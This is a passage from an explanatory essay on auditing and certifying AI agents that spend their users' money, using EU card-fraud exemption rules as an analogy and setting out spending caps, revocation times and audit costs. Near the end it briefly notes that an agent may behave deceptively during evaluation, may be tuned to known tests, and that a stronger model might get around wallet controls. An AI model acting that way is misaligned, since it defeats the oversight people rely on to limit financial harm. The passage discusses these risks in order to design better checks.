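So a provider with €100 million of online card payments could have up to €130,000 of fraud and still use the exemption for payments up to €100. To use it for payments up to €500, the provider would have to keep fraud to €10,000 or less. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation, defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money.

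The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) also requires providers that use the exemptions to record these figures at least once a quarter. Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a comment on the draft rules, explains that a provider would lose the exemption if its fraud rate stayed too high for two consecutive quarters. A provider therefore gains freedom through a good record and can lose it through a bad one, and the regulator doesn't have to judge how well its fraud software works.

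### What an agent's error rate would measure

The same fraud rate would measure little of an agent's judgement. Booking the family's flights for the wrong weekend probably wouldn't raise it, because a bank would usually treat the payment as authorised and not fraudulent. A separate rate could divide the value of purchases the principal would have refused, had they known the facts, by the value of all the agent's purchases.

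Nobody appears to have measured this rate for agents that spend their users' money. If 1% of purchases by value are wrong, as in the earlier examples, the rate is almost eight times the loosest European limit for cards. The comparison is rough because a wrong purchase, unlike most fraudulent ones, may still be worth something to the buyer.

An auditor could estimate the share of wrong purchases by reviewing a random sample and comparing each purchase with the original request. Counting complaints would give too low a figure, because people don't always notice a poor purchase. By the rule of thumb used earlier, showing that the share is below 0.13% requires reviewing about 2,300 purchases without finding an error. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, it requires about 4,600, which would cost $9,200 at $2 per review. With the same reviewer, showing that the share is below 0.01%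 would require 60,000 purchases and cost $120,000.

Reviewers will also disagree. If two sensible people differ on whether 3 hotel bookings out of 100 were mistakes, their disagreement is more than 20 times as large as the 0.13% that the audit is trying to detect. It would be better to measure two things separately:

- How often the agent breaks a stated instruction, for example by booking the wrong date, buying the wrong size or paying a bill twice. Reviewers should mostly agree on these, so a rate makes sense.
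- How well the agent chooses when several options meet the instructions. A tester could ask people to make the same purchases, then show reviewers both choices without revealing which is the agent's. The result is how often reviewers prefer each one, not an error rate.

The auditor should report errors by number as well as by value. Consult Hyperion points out that a provider could have many small fraudulent payments and still qualify for the exemption. An agent that makes one good $5,000 purchase and 1,000 useless five-cent data requests has an error rate of about 1% by value but about 99.9% by number.

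Purchases that a person approved should also be counted separately. The European Banking Authority explains that the European fraud rate combines payments made with strong authentication and those made under the exemptions. If an agent's rate combined approved and unapproved purchases in the same way, careful reviewers could lower it enough to make the agent look ready to work without review.

### The same items for two agents

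Suppose a research firm has an agent that buys data by the call, and a manufacturer has one that pays supplier invoices. Both companies could complete the eight items as follows:

| Item | Buying data | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible principal | The research firm | The manufacturer |
| Permitted acts | Pay 12 listed sellers up to 10 cents a call; no subscriptions | Pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 an invoice, into bank accounts already on file |
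| Maximum loss | $10 | $25,000 |
| Where the rules are enforced | A wallet outside the agent's process | The manufacturer's bank, under a written agreement |
| Who can change the rules | The research director | Two finance managers together |
| Time to revoke | One day | 15 minutes |
| When a person must decide | Before adding a seller or another $10 | Before paying a new supplier, a changed bank account or more than $5,000 |
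| Record | The question, the seller, the price and the data received | The order, the invoice, proof of delivery and any approvals |

Slow revocation is acceptable for the data agent because its $10 budget never resets. The invoice agent has a rolling cap of $25,000 a day, shared with its sub-agents, so its maximum loss depends on how often somebody checks it. One check each morning wouldn't be enough, because if the agent went wrong just after Monday's check, it could spend $25,000 that morning and another $25,000 on Tuesday before anyone stopped it. The manufacturer therefore checks every morning and afternoon, and the bank refuses the agent's payments from Friday evening until someone has checked on Monday. Without the weekend block, the agent could lose $75,000 in 60 hours.

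It is hard to say which agent is more constrained. The invoice agent can be revoked faster and needs more human approval, but it can lose 2,500 times as much money. Its errors are also easier to measure, because the manufacturer can compare each invoice with an order and a delivery. The research firm may not find out for weeks that a data set was useless.

### When the model changes

Developers update their models constantly, so the tests behind any certificate may have been run on an agent that no longer exists. This is a serious problem for evidence about judgement. In Shajari's prototype, replacing the model made the old model's test results inapplicable and reduced the agent's authority. A provider that changed its model every month and repeated the $9,200 audit each time would spend about $110,000 a year.

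Results from most of the other tests should stay valid longer. A $10 wallet still contains $10 after a model update, and the tests of the wallet's rules used a hostile program in place of the model, so their results didn't depend on the model. But that program tries only the attacks that somebody thought of, and a more capable model may find others. A tester should therefore also let each new model try to get around the controls.

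A developer could reduce the cost of changing models by giving the new model old purchase requests and comparing its choices with the previous model's, without buying anything. The new model could start with a lower spending limit and regain the old one as its record grows. The wallet can apply the lower limit only if it detects that the model has changed. A provider might alter a model without changing its name, so certification should require providers to disclose updates.

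### When a certificate makes people careless

Passing a test can also make an agent's user too confident. Suppose an agent gets 1% of purchases wrong and its user catches half of those errors, leaving 0.5% of purchases wrong and uncaught. The user then switches to a certified agent that gets only 0.5% wrong and, trusting the certificate, stops reviewing its purchases. The rate of uncaught errors is still 0.5%, so the user has saved time but is no safer. If they also let the new agent spend twice as much, they will lose twice as much to errors.

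The tests may also be easier than real use. The World Economic Forum accepts that a test environment can't fully reproduce the complexity of real operation, and warns that an agent may behave deceptively during evaluation. Developers can also tune an agent to known test cases. Keeping some cases secret and checking samples of real purchases would help with both problems, but neither would show how an agent responds to an attack nobody has tried yet.

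A certificate would be less misleading if it gave the maximum loss in money instead of labelling the agent "safe". If the tests of the wallet are right, a user who reads "this agent can lose up to $1,140 before you stop it" knows what a failure could cost, even if the tests of the agent's judgement are wrong.
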